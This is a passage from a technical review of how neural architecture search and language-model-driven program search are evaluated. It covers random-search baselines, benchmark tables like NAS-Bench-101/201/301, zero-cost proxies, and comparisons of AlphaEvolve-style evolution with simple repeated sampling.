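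Better rankings do not guarantee a better search, though. On NASBench-101, Pourchot and colleagues found decent agreement between shared-weight scores and true accuracies, but searches guided by those scores were seldom significantly better than random search with the same computing time. The usual remedy is to treat the shared-weight ranking as a shortlist. In *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search*, Dhanush M and Joseph (2026) let each shared operation adapt slightly to its input, which should reduce interference. Independent training still changed the order of their shortlisted candidates in both image classification and a second task.

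### Eight methods on five datasets

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, extended the comparison with random sampling to eight methods and five image datasets. Each method has its own search space and training code, so raw accuracies are not comparable. They therefore compared each method only with random architectures from its own space, trained with its own code, using eight searches and eight random draws in each case. They report the relative improvement:

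RI = 100 × (method accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

The CIFAR-10 figures in the earlier table give NAO a relative improvement of 100 × (96.86 − 96.44)/96.44, or 0.44%. Yang and colleagues also got 0.44% for NAO in their own runs. The two studies agree less well on ENAS, with 0.36% from the table and 0.01% from Yang and colleagues.

| Dataset | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANET | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
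|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

The 40 results range from −3.44% to 2.87% and average 0.14%. Twenty-seven are positive. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat random sampling on all five datasets.

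Seven of the eight methods beat random sampling on CIFAR-10, the dataset their designers had tuned them on, compared with 20 of 32 results on the other four datasets. CNAS had the largest improvement on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random sampling on the other four. The designers seem to have overfitted by choosing settings that suit one dataset. Yang and colleagues note that none of the methods' papers reported how long that tuning took, so the published search times leave it out.

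Relative improvement can only be small when the baseline accuracy is already high. If random architectures reach 97%, even a perfect method would show a relative improvement of only 3.1%, which partly explains small values on CIFAR-10. The harder datasets left more room for improvement, and the searches' gains there varied.

### Training tricks outweigh the choice of architecture

Yang and colleagues noticed that the gaps between different methods' random baselines were larger than the gap between any method and its own baseline. They suspected that the final training was responsible, so they drew eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 under a series of protocols. The simplest ran for 600 epochs with no extras. The fullest ran for 1,500 epochs with wider layers and several well-known tricks, such as blanking out a square of each training image, applying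 stronger image distortions and randomly dropping connections.

Average accuracy differed by over 3 percentage points between these extremes, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the fullest protocol, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

Training tricks make a comparison misleading when only some architectures get them, as when a new method uses the latest protocol but takes its baseline's accuracy from an older paper. *Can Weight Sharing Outperform Random Architecture Search?* gives a clear example on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. MobileNetV2, a network designed by hand, had a published accuracy of 72.0%, which later searched networks overtook. When trained with the settings used for the searched networks, MobileNetV2 reached 73.3%, so some of the credit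 given to those searches belonged to better training.

### How little there was to find

Yang and colleagues next fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space with the usual DARTS protocol. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above the average. If accuracies follow a bell curve, nearly one random architecture in five would match or beat it.

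Some of that narrow spread comes from randomness in training. When they trained 32 architectures with two different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. If this noise is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.12 points per run, which would account for roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214. The rankings from the two seeds had a tau of 0.48, so about one pair in four switched order even with full training. A proxy evaluation could not be expected to rank these architectures much more consistently.

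The same caution applies to the finding about depth, because the experiment doesn't separate an effect of depth from ordinary noise. Many methods search with a network of 8 cells and then build the final one from 20. Rankings of 32 architectures at two depths had a tau of 0.54, with some architectures moving 18 places. Yang and colleagues take this as proof that changing the depth misleads the search, but changing only the seed changed the ranking slightly more.

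They also replaced the operations DARTS chooses from with deliberately inferior ones, such as plain convolutions with filters up to 11 pixels wide, which use many more weights for the same job. The average accuracy of 56 random architectures fell by just 0.18 percentage points. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the structure of the cells and the way they fit together, which people had fixed beforehand, rather than from the operations the search selects.

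### Weak strategies or well-built spaces

One explanation for these results is that the search strategies were poor. The evidence from the small search spaces supports this, since the methods missed better architectures that existed there. ENAS performed better with accurate scores, which suggests that the proxy evaluation was more at fault than the controller, although flaws in either count against a method that depends on shared weights.

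The second reading is that experts had built the search space so well that little improvement was left to find. This fits the standard DARTS space better. The best of 214 random architectures was only half a point above the average, and part of that lead was luck. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DARTS beat random sampling by about 0.3 points. With eight architectures on each side and a standard deviation of 0.23, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12 points, so the gain is probably real, and it is a fair share of the small improvement available.

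If narrow spaces were hiding the value of search, it should show in wider ones. *Can Weight Sharing Outperform Random Architecture Search?* reports validation accuracies for three ImageNet spaces of increasing size, containing up to about 10^21, 10^28 and 10^43 architectures. All candidates had to run at nearly the same speed.

| Search space | Average random architecture (%) | Best of 50 random (%) | Searched (%) | Relative improvement (%) |
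|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 74.1 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 72.1 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 6.0 |
| Largest | 71.7 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 6.8 |

The results for the searched architectures are averages over five complete searches. Their lead over the average architecture more than doubles from the smallest search space to the largest, mostly because the average architecture gets worse. These results are much stronger than any on CIFAR-10, and they are evidence against any general claim that architecture search is no better than chance.

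They also show how much relative improvement can overstate a search strategy's contribution. In each space, picking the best of 50 random architectures achieves nearly three fifths of the gain. The remaining 0.9 to 2.0 points are the better measure of what the search added, and the strategy used less than half the compute of the random search.

A well-built search space is still decisive when a language model builds it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a first network, divides it into slots and writes several alternatives for each slot. A conventional search then tries combinations. Random search and an evolutionary strategy each won on three of the six test tasks, and the choice of space mattered far more than the choice of search method. On a task built from tiled CIFAR-10 images, random search had an error of 11.3% after 160 evaluations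 in the model's space, against 69.1% after 1,000 evaluations in a much broader space built from basic operations.

The language model also chose the training settings, so Jeong and colleagues checked whether these explained the gains. On the tiled images, the model's first architecture had an error of 69.6%. Tuning only the training settings for 160 evaluations reduced this to 57.2%, while letting the model change the architecture as well reduced it to 11.2%. Architecture mattered more than training on five of the six tasks. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in the DARTS search space, where architectures perform about equally well.

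## How NAS researchers repaired their experiments

The critics of 2019 and 2020 had shown what a fair test of a search strategy requires, but most research groups could not afford one. Researchers responded with a checklist of good practice. They also trained every architecture in a search space in advance, so that anyone could repeat a search hundreds of times by looking up the results. Under these conditions, some search strategies did beat random search, though the best strategy and the size of its lead depended heavily on the benchmark.

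### The checklist

Lindauer and Hutter proposed 14 practices in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), then condensed them into 16 questions for authors and reviewers in *The NAS Best Practices Checklist* (2021).

Five questions concern released material. Authors should publish the code for the search space, the search method and the training of the final architectures, with the settings and random seeds for both the search and the final training. Li and Talwalkar had looked for much the same material in 12 papers, and none supplied all of it. Even DARTS, which Lindauer and Hutter recommend as a benchmark, lacked the settings for the 100-epoch runs used to choose its final architecture. Lindauer and Hutter also advise releasing untidy code at once, because code that authors promise to clean up and publish later tends never to appear.

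Eight of the checklist's questions concern comparisons. All methods should use the same NAS benchmark, meaning the same dataset and test split, search space, and training code with fixed settings. Two papers that both report CIFAR-10 accuracy meet only part of this condition. Authors should also control for hardware and software versions, choose the final architecture in the same way for every method, and run ablations, which change or remove one component at a time to find which one produces the gain. They should plot performance against compute, compare with random search, repeat everything with several seeds, and use precomputed benchmarks for most tests. In their paper, Lindauer and Hutter also ask for random sampling, but the checklist omits it, so an author can satisfy every item without reporting how good an average architecture is.

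The last three questions cover how the authors tuned their method and what that cost, the time for the whole procedure, and the remaining details of the set-up. If a method runs k searches and then validates each result, its cost is

k × (time per search + time per validation)

The total for Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS on images is 4 × (1 + 1.5) = 10 GPU-days, compared with 1 for a single search. The total should also include tuning for a new dataset. Lindauer and Hutter had often heard that some method works only after such tuning, and they object that people then adjust the search method by hand instead of designing networks by hand.

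The checklist is voluntary. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter accept that researchers can't always follow all of it. Compute was the main obstacle, as one of the few early studies to run a fair comparison shows.

### Evolution against random search at full price

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared an evolutionary strategy with random search and with the reinforcement learning controller of Zoph and colleagues. All three used the same search space and the same code for building, training and scoring networks.

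Regularized evolution starts by training 100 random architectures. It then draws 25 of them at random, takes the most accurate as the parent, and creates a child by making one random change, such as replacing an operation or rerouting a connection. It trains the child, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member. Older evolutionary methods remove the worst member instead, which lets a network that scored well by luck survive and produce many children. Because regularized evolution removes members by age, an architecture can last only if copies of it keep scoring well when retrained, which gives the method some protection against best-of-N inflation.

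Real and colleagues ran each strategy five times, and each run evaluated 20,000 networks. Evolution and reinforcement learning both did better than random search. Evolution reached half of its eventual accuracy in about half the time reinforcement learning took, but the two ended with about equal accuracy. After the researchers enlarged the winning networks and trained them fully, the evolved networks were more accurate than those from random search and used a similar amount of computation per image. They matched the accuracy of the reinforcement learning networks with less computation.

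This is good evidence for a search claim. Its main weakness is that Real and colleagues tried five settings for evolution and eight for reinforcement learning, while random search has nothing to tune, although they had decided beforehand to leave the tuning runs out of the reported results. The result claim for their best network, AmoebaNet-A, is based on a less controlled comparison. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 3.34%, against 3.41% for a slightly larger network found by reinforcement learning, but Real and colleagues note that they could not be sure the training code was identical.

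Each run used 450 GPUs for about a week, so fifteen runs took roughly 47,000 GPU-days, or 129 years on a single GPU, not counting tuning.

### Training every architecture in advance

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built *NAS-Bench-101*, a table of training results that other researchers can look up instead of training the networks themselves. They limited each cell to at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation. Their encoding has about 510 million combinations, but many are invalid and many others describe the same computation, which leaves 423,624 distinct architectures. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs. The table covers more than five million trained networks, which took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

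A search looks up each candidate in the table instead of training it. The program returns the validation accuracy of one of the candidate's three training runs, chosen at random, and adds that run's training time to a simulated clock. The search therefore has realistic noise and a realistic time budget, but it finishes almost at once. Ying and colleagues ran each of their strategies 500 times, with up to 115 simulated days per run. Without the table, these runs would have taken more than 900 TPU-years.

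The table also supplies a known best answer. The best architecture has an average test accuracy of 94.32% (Yu and colleagues' figure of 95.06% for the best network is a different measure). A search can then be scored by its regret:

regret = accuracy of the best architecture − accuracy of the architecture found

A search that returns a network with 94.0% accuracy has a regret of 0.32 points. Test accuracies are measured on images not used in the search and averaged over three training runs, which removes most of the best-of-N inflation. Some inflation remains because the run the search looked up may be one of the three.

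Regularized evolution and two methods that fit a statistical model to past scores, SMAC and BOHB, did best. They overtook random search after the equivalent of about 25 trained architectures, reached its final performance about five times faster (a multiple of about five in Li and Talwalkar's terms), and kept improving. Reinforcement learning also beat random search but improved much more slowly, and TPE, another model-based method, did no better than random search. With 500 runs of each method, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The budgets were still not fully matched, because the researchers reported results for most methods using the best settings they had found on this same benchmark.

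ENAS and DARTS could not be run directly on NAS-Bench-101, because its limit of nine connections does not fit methods that share weights. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) uses a smaller cell without that limit. The cell has six connections, each carrying one of five operations, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Dong and Yang trained all of them on three image datasets, with fixed splits into training, validation and test images, and published the accuracy after every epoch. A weight-sharing method still has to run its own search, but anyone can look up the accuracy of the architecture it chooses.

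### Predicting what nobody can train

The DARTS search space has more than 10^18 architectures, far too many to train and tabulate. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) trained about 60,000 of them and fitted models that predict the accuracy of the rest. The resulting benchmark is called NAS-Bench-301.

Predictions from a fitted model can be more accurate than a table of measurements, because each table entry is itself an estimate from a few noisy training runs. Zela and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-101 by using one training run per architecture to predict the average of the other two. The single run, used as a table entry, was off by 0.45 percentage points on average. A model fitted to these single runs was off by 0.34, because it also draws on similar architectures. The model needed only about 21,500 architectures, a twentieth of the table, to match the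 table's accuracy.

In the real DARTS space, random search failed to find any of the best architectures in tens of thousands of trials, while BANANAS, a strategy guided by a learned predictor, found better ones orders of magnitude faster. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that nearly all DARTS architectures are about equally accurate, because a strategy can save an enormous amount of compute in reaching a very small improvement. Claims about speed and accuracy therefore need separate figures. In a second space, built for the CIFAR-100 images and containing about 10^21 architectures, the improvement was larger. Evolution was at least 8 times faster than a random search of 2,500 architectures, and HEBO, a model-based method, was at least 16 times faster. Their errors were one to two points lower. The real searches behind these comparisons took too much compute to repeat much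 (in the DARTS space each strategy was run only once), but repeated runs on the fitted models gave similar results.

Fast repetition also overturned an earlier conclusion about local search, a method that keeps moving to a better neighbouring architecture. An earlier team had run it for 11.8 GPU-days in the DARTS space and concluded that it works badly in large spaces. Zela and colleagues reproduced that result in seconds on their fitted models. When they let the search run ten times longer, it went from worse than random search to one of the best methods, and a longer run in the real space confirmed the change. Comparing the methods at a single budget would have missed this change in ranking, which is why the checklist includes performance over time.

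### Whether the rankings carry over

Most papers tested their methods on only one or two families of benchmarks. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (Mehta, White and colleagues, 2022) put nearly all the available benchmarks behind a common interface and compared five search strategies in 25 settings, including speech recognition and language. Each strategy could try 200 architectures, and the results are averages over ten seeds. The table shows each strategy's average rank among the five, where 1 is best and 3 is the middle. NPENAS combines evolution with a learned predictor.

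| Benchmarks | Random search | Regularized evolution | Local search | BANANAS | NPENAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 and 201 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| All others | 3.06 | 2.11 | 3.13 | 2.83 | 3.87 |
| All 25 settings | 3.47 | 2.36 | 2.66 | 3.02 | 3.48 |

On the two most popular benchmarks, random search ranks last and local search ranks first. On the others, random search rises to third, ahead of local search and NPENAS. A researcher who had tested NPENAS only on the two popular benchmarks would have concluded that it clearly beats random search. Regularized evolution has the best average rank overall, yet it lost to random search in three cases. These rankings show that a win on one benchmark may not carry over to another, though they don't measure the size of the differences.

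A strategy's settings transferred even less well. Those tuned on one search space often did badly on another, and sometimes on a different task within the same space. Architecture rankings do not always transfer either. *NAS-Bench-360* (2021) compares the NAS-Bench-201 architectures on a wider range of tasks. Their rankings agree closely across image classification datasets but are uncorrelated on more varied tasks.

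Lindauer and Hutter had already noted that CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank still dominated more than 300 papers after Zoph and Le, and compared this to testing on a training set of two examples. The tables made comparisons fairer but encouraged researchers to keep using the same few datasets, because quick look-ups exist for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not for most other data, as *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (2024) points out. On a fitted benchmark, a search method that uses the same kind of model as the benchmark may do well by matching the benchmark's errors, so Zela and colleagues advise against testing such a method on that benchmark alone.

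### Counting parameters

Some researchers tried to avoid training altogether by using zero-cost proxies, which score an untrained network in a few seconds, usually from one small batch of data. One such proxy measures how differently the network responds to different images. Many of these scores rank architectures better than chance. But larger networks also tend to be more accurate in these search spaces, so a score could do this just by measuring size.

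*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 predictors on 28 tasks. Two were deliberately trivial: the number of parameters (the network's weights) and the number of arithmetic operations needed to process an input. Across the benchmarks, the operation count and a predictor called nwot agreed best with true accuracy. Two established predictors, snip and grasp, did well on NAS-Bench-201, but both trivial counts beat them on average on the other benchmarks. Someone who had compared snip only with random guessing on NAS-Bench-201 would have overrated it.

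Krishnakumar and colleagues found that the more elaborate proxies still hold information that the others lack, and that adding all 13 proxies to the prediction models used in NAS improved the models' rankings by up to 42%. According to *GreenFactory* (2025), a recent method called AZ-NAS uses the trivial baseline, operation count, as one of its four scores.

### Baselines in recent work

Random search is now a familiar baseline, at least where a table of precomputed results lets researchers run it with almost no compute. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (Cassimon, Mercelis and Mets, 2024) compares its method with random search and local search on NAS-Bench-101 and 301. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, calls random search a strong baseline that often matches more structured methods on a fixed budget. Other practices have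 spread less evenly. *GreenMachine* (2024) criticises EZNAS, a program that searches for new proxies, because EZNAS's designers did not explain how they had evaluated the rival proxies. These examples do not come from a systematic count.

Researchers have added new controls for searches driven by language models. In *LM-Searcher* (2025), a language model is given earlier architectures with their scores and proposes the next one. On NAS-Bench-201, its choices averaged 94.20% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs. The benchmark had been public for years, so the model might have been reproducing good designs from its training data instead of learning from the scores. To test this, the researchers shuffled the scores among the architectures, and performance dropped significantly. The model evidently used the scores, but false scores could also hurt a model that would have done well with none.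 Running the search without scores would show whether the model needed them.

Jeong and colleagues found that random search did as well as evolution in a search space written by a language model. When they repeated the experiment with a weaker model, it wrote faulty building blocks. The search could not make up for these faults, and it improved results on one of six tasks and made the rest worse.

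*AutoMem* (2026) extends architecture search to the memory systems of language-model agents. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, an agent without memory scored 65.0%, the best of ten random memory designs scored 69.7%, and the design found by the AutoMem search scored 71.5%. If the test used GAIA's public set of 165 questions, which fits these percentages, the searched design answered three more questions correctly than the best random one. The random score is inflated because the researchers picked the best of the ten designs on the same questions they report. When they picked the best random design on a small batch of questions to save compute, it scored 63.0% on the full set, lower than the agent without memory.

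## Program search with language models against repeated sampling

NAS chooses from parts that people wrote in advance, whereas a language model can write whole programs. A search that uses one can therefore consider anything that runs and can be scored, such as a geometric construction, a scheduling rule, an agent's workflow or a reward function. Research groups have built elaborate evolutionary systems to do this. In 2026, a controlled study compared several of them with simple repeated sampling, much as Li and Talwalkar had compared NAS methods with random search.

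### How a program evolves

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the output. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a parent program and a few others from a database of earlier programs.
2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
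3. It applies the model's edits to the parent.
4. It runs and scores the new program, then stores it in the database.

High-scoring programs are more likely to become parents. The database also preserves some variety by keeping "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately. A typical run repeats the cycle hundreds to thousands of times, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026).

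One test problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square without overlap, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. A program returns 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle), and the scorer checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. The program is often itself a search procedure. For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gave each new program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far.

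ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, aims to need fewer programs. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, choose parents with probability proportional to

σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1/(1 + number of offspring)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the score matters. Suppose one program scores well above the median, so that the first factor is 0.9, but already has four offspring. Its weight is 0.9/5 = 0.18. A program at the median with no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so it is almost three times as likely to be chosen. ShinkaEvolve also rejects programs that are too similar to existing ones, and it sends more requests to the language models whose edits have helped most. It improved on AlphaEvolve's circle packing after trying only 150 programs.

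ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), by Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), applies the same idea to agent scaffolds, programs that answer a question by calling a language model several times. A second language model writes new scaffolds after seeing earlier ones, and the search keeps the one that scores best on validation questions.

### Nine mathematical bounds at 20 dollars each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two much simpler methods. One, independent sampling, gives a language model the same prompt repeatedly, runs every program and keeps the best. This is random search with the language model generating the candidates.

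Conditioned sampling works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, each prompt also contains three programs with their scores, picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation. After ten generations, the method starts over. The model can build on earlier programs, but the method never favours high-scoring ones.

The researchers took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method 20 dollars per problem in language-model fees, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt with minimal hints. The training data ended in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models could not have memorised its new bounds. AlphaEvolve is not public, so the table gives its published results, which probably cost far more to obtain.

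| Problem (direction of improvement) | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.510 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
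| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
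| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling was therefore somewhat weaker than ShinkaEvolve, and conditioned sampling was about as good. Conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve each improved on the best bounds from before AlphaEvolve on four problems.

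ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost more than 70 dollars each time. Gideoni and colleagues estimated how lucky the baselines had been, but could not do the same for ShinkaEvolve. For independent sampling, they generated n = 2,000 programs, counted the number c that matched ShinkaEvolve's score, and calculated the chance that k programs drawn from the 2,000 would include at least one of these:

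1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two programs match the score and the budget pays for 1,000, the chance is about 75%. Both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve on this measure at every budget up to 20 dollars, but the score they had to match was still the result of one run.

The comparison was otherwise careful. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive, and Robert Lange, who led the work on ShinkaEvolve, helped with its runs.

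Earlier experiments had favoured evolution. Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve and a version without evolution, which always started from the same initial program, three times each on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The version without evolution did clearly worse. Lange and colleagues found the same for ShinkaEvolve on circle packing. Gideoni's results partly agree, since independent sampling also did worse than ShinkaEvolve on circle packing. However, the earlier experiments removed both the selection of good programs and the chance to build on any earlier program. Conditioned sampling removes only the selection, and it came within 0.0001 of ShinkaEvolve on that task.

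### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and expert advice to try circles of different sizes, pay attention to corners and edges, and use a specific, suitable software package to optimise the radii. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs. With a prompt that stated little more than the problem, it did so in one run out of three.

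Six runs are too few to be sure that the hints helped. If they made no difference, the four successful runs would still include all three runs with hints one time in five. Even so, a comparison is unfair when only one method gets such hints, and Gideoni and colleagues report that many papers use different prompts for the methods they compare. Prior knowledge is part of a matched budget, but it is easy to overlook when it consists of a few lines of text.

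Giving every method the same hints does not fully solve the problem. With ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, the score for independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and for conditioned sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make. With a different hint, a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing with 1,000 programs. A fair test might spend equal effort finding hints that suit each method, though this is much harder to standardise than a minimal prompt.

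### Changing the problem instead of the search

The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions, the two cannot both become permanently non-negative very close to zero. The problem is to minimize the product of the distances from zero at which this happens, and any valid function gives an upper bound. AlphaEvolve used earlier mathematicians' formulation, which builds the function from four standard components, and searched for the best proportions. This lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

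ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached 0.3521, which suggests that this is the best bound possible with four components. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the components to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight of them, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same 20 dollars. The new formulation improved the bound by about 0.0039, roughly twenty times the improvement from searching within the old formulation.

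Making the search space smaller, by capping each circle's radius at 0.1, had the opposite effect. All three methods reached a sum of radii of 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. As in the narrow DARTS space, the people who set up the problem had largely decided how good the result could be.

Such ties are weak evidence that the search strategies are equally good, because any adequate strategy will reach a low ceiling. The methods differed on problems where they had not reached a ceiling, such as the autocorrelation inequalities and the kissing number, but none was consistently ahead.

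The designers of AlphaEvolve also recognise how much it matters how a problem is formulated. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to present them to it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) covers AlphaEvolve's use on 67 problems. As Gideoni and colleagues note, the paper reports that a good formulation, or a mention of the right theorem, can decide whether the system finds an improvement or gets stuck.

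### Agent designs that won by luck

A packing has an exact score, but an agent scaffold's score varies from test to test. Gideoni and colleagues compared ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each scaffold could call a small language model up to ten times per question. The searches scored every scaffold by asking each 2024 question three times, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

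The winners of all three searches lost more than 10 percentage points between validation and test. They also did worse on the test than a plain majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at the same question. The majority votes lost about 5 points, so harder test questions probably explain about half of the winners' drop.

Best-of-N inflation can explain the rest. The researchers estimate that they would have to ask each question more than 60 times to reduce the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point. With three repetitions, it is about 2.2 points. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points above its true accuracy by chance. The winners' validation scores did fall when the researchers retested them with ten repetitions. In a comparison of single runs, ShinkaEvolve's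 scaffold beat the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49, which is no better than chance.

Lange and colleagues had reported that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold clearly outperformed majority voting, but for the main result they tested it on the same 2024 questions used in the search. The new comparison is also flawed, because the searches used different language models to write the scaffolds. ADAS did worse with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it used the older GPT-4o.

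### Staged re-evaluation and the probability of dominance

Testing every scaffold many times would be expensive, since one evaluation typically costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, in which all candidates get a short test and only the promising ones get a longer one. Suppose 50 scaffolds each run through the question set three times, and the best ten then run through it another ten times. This takes 150 + 100 = 250 passes, half of the 500 needed to test all 50 ten times.

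They also propose a new way to choose among the finalists. The probability of improvement, an existing measure, is the chance that one run of method A scores higher than one run of method B, counting a tie as half a win. Suppose A always scores 20%, while B scores 12% in 90% of runs and 100% in the rest. B has the higher average, 20.8%, but A wins 90% of the comparisons.

The probability of dominance extends this to several candidates. It is the chance that one run of a candidate beats one run of every other candidate, with ties shared among the leaders. Suppose A scores 60 or 70 with equal probability, B always scores 65, and C scores 50 or 80 with equal probability. All three average 65. C wins whenever it scores 80, so its probability of dominance is 0.5. When C scores 50, A wins if it scores 70 and B wins if A scores 60, so A and B each have a probability of 0.25. The measure ranks the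 steady candidate first in the first example and the most erratic one first in the second. Someone who cares about average accuracy over many questions might reasonably prefer to compare averages, once there are enough repetitions to make them reliable.

With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that outperformed all the earlier winners on the test questions, but it was still only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. Gideoni and colleagues introduced the two changes together, so the effect of each is unknown.

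### Competitions with limited time or few programs

The first of two further tests with other kinds of budget gave each method 24 hours and one graphics processor for each of ten past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Gideoni and colleagues compared independent and conditioned sampling with AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for this kind of task. They let both baselines debug their programs because first drafts almost never ran without errors. Conditioned sampling then beat AIDE in six competitions, and the two methods would have won five medals each. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two competitions, so access to earlier programs seems to matter much more here than on the mathematical problems.

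The second test used ten programming contest tasks that require a good approximate solution to a hard optimisation problem. Each method could write 50 programs per task. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may do worse with so few programs because it sometimes edits a program where the baselines write a new one, or because it follows one line of development too closely.

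### Larger budgets and more tasks

Twenty dollars may be too little for evolution to show a benefit. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used budgets of hundreds of dollars per problem. Their agents write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. The full agent evolves a population of unfinished proofs. A proof is either valid or not, which gives no ranking of unfinished proofs, so the agent uses other language models to judge which look most promising. It can also call AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

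The basic agent has no population and no AlphaProof. Its copies work separately, and each one writes a proof, reads the checker's error messages and tries again. Given 100 attempts at each of the nine problems, it solved them all. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on two of the problems and about twice as expensive on the others.

Tsoukalas and colleagues made this comparison only on the nine problems the full agent had already solved. That choice favours the full agent, which makes the basic agent's success more striking, but nobody knows how many of the other 344 problems the basic agent would have solved. The basic agent also does more than sample independently, because each copy learns from its errors. The result therefore casts doubt on the value of the evolving population, but not of feedback. The language model mattered too, since versions of the basic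 agent with smaller models solved none of the nine.

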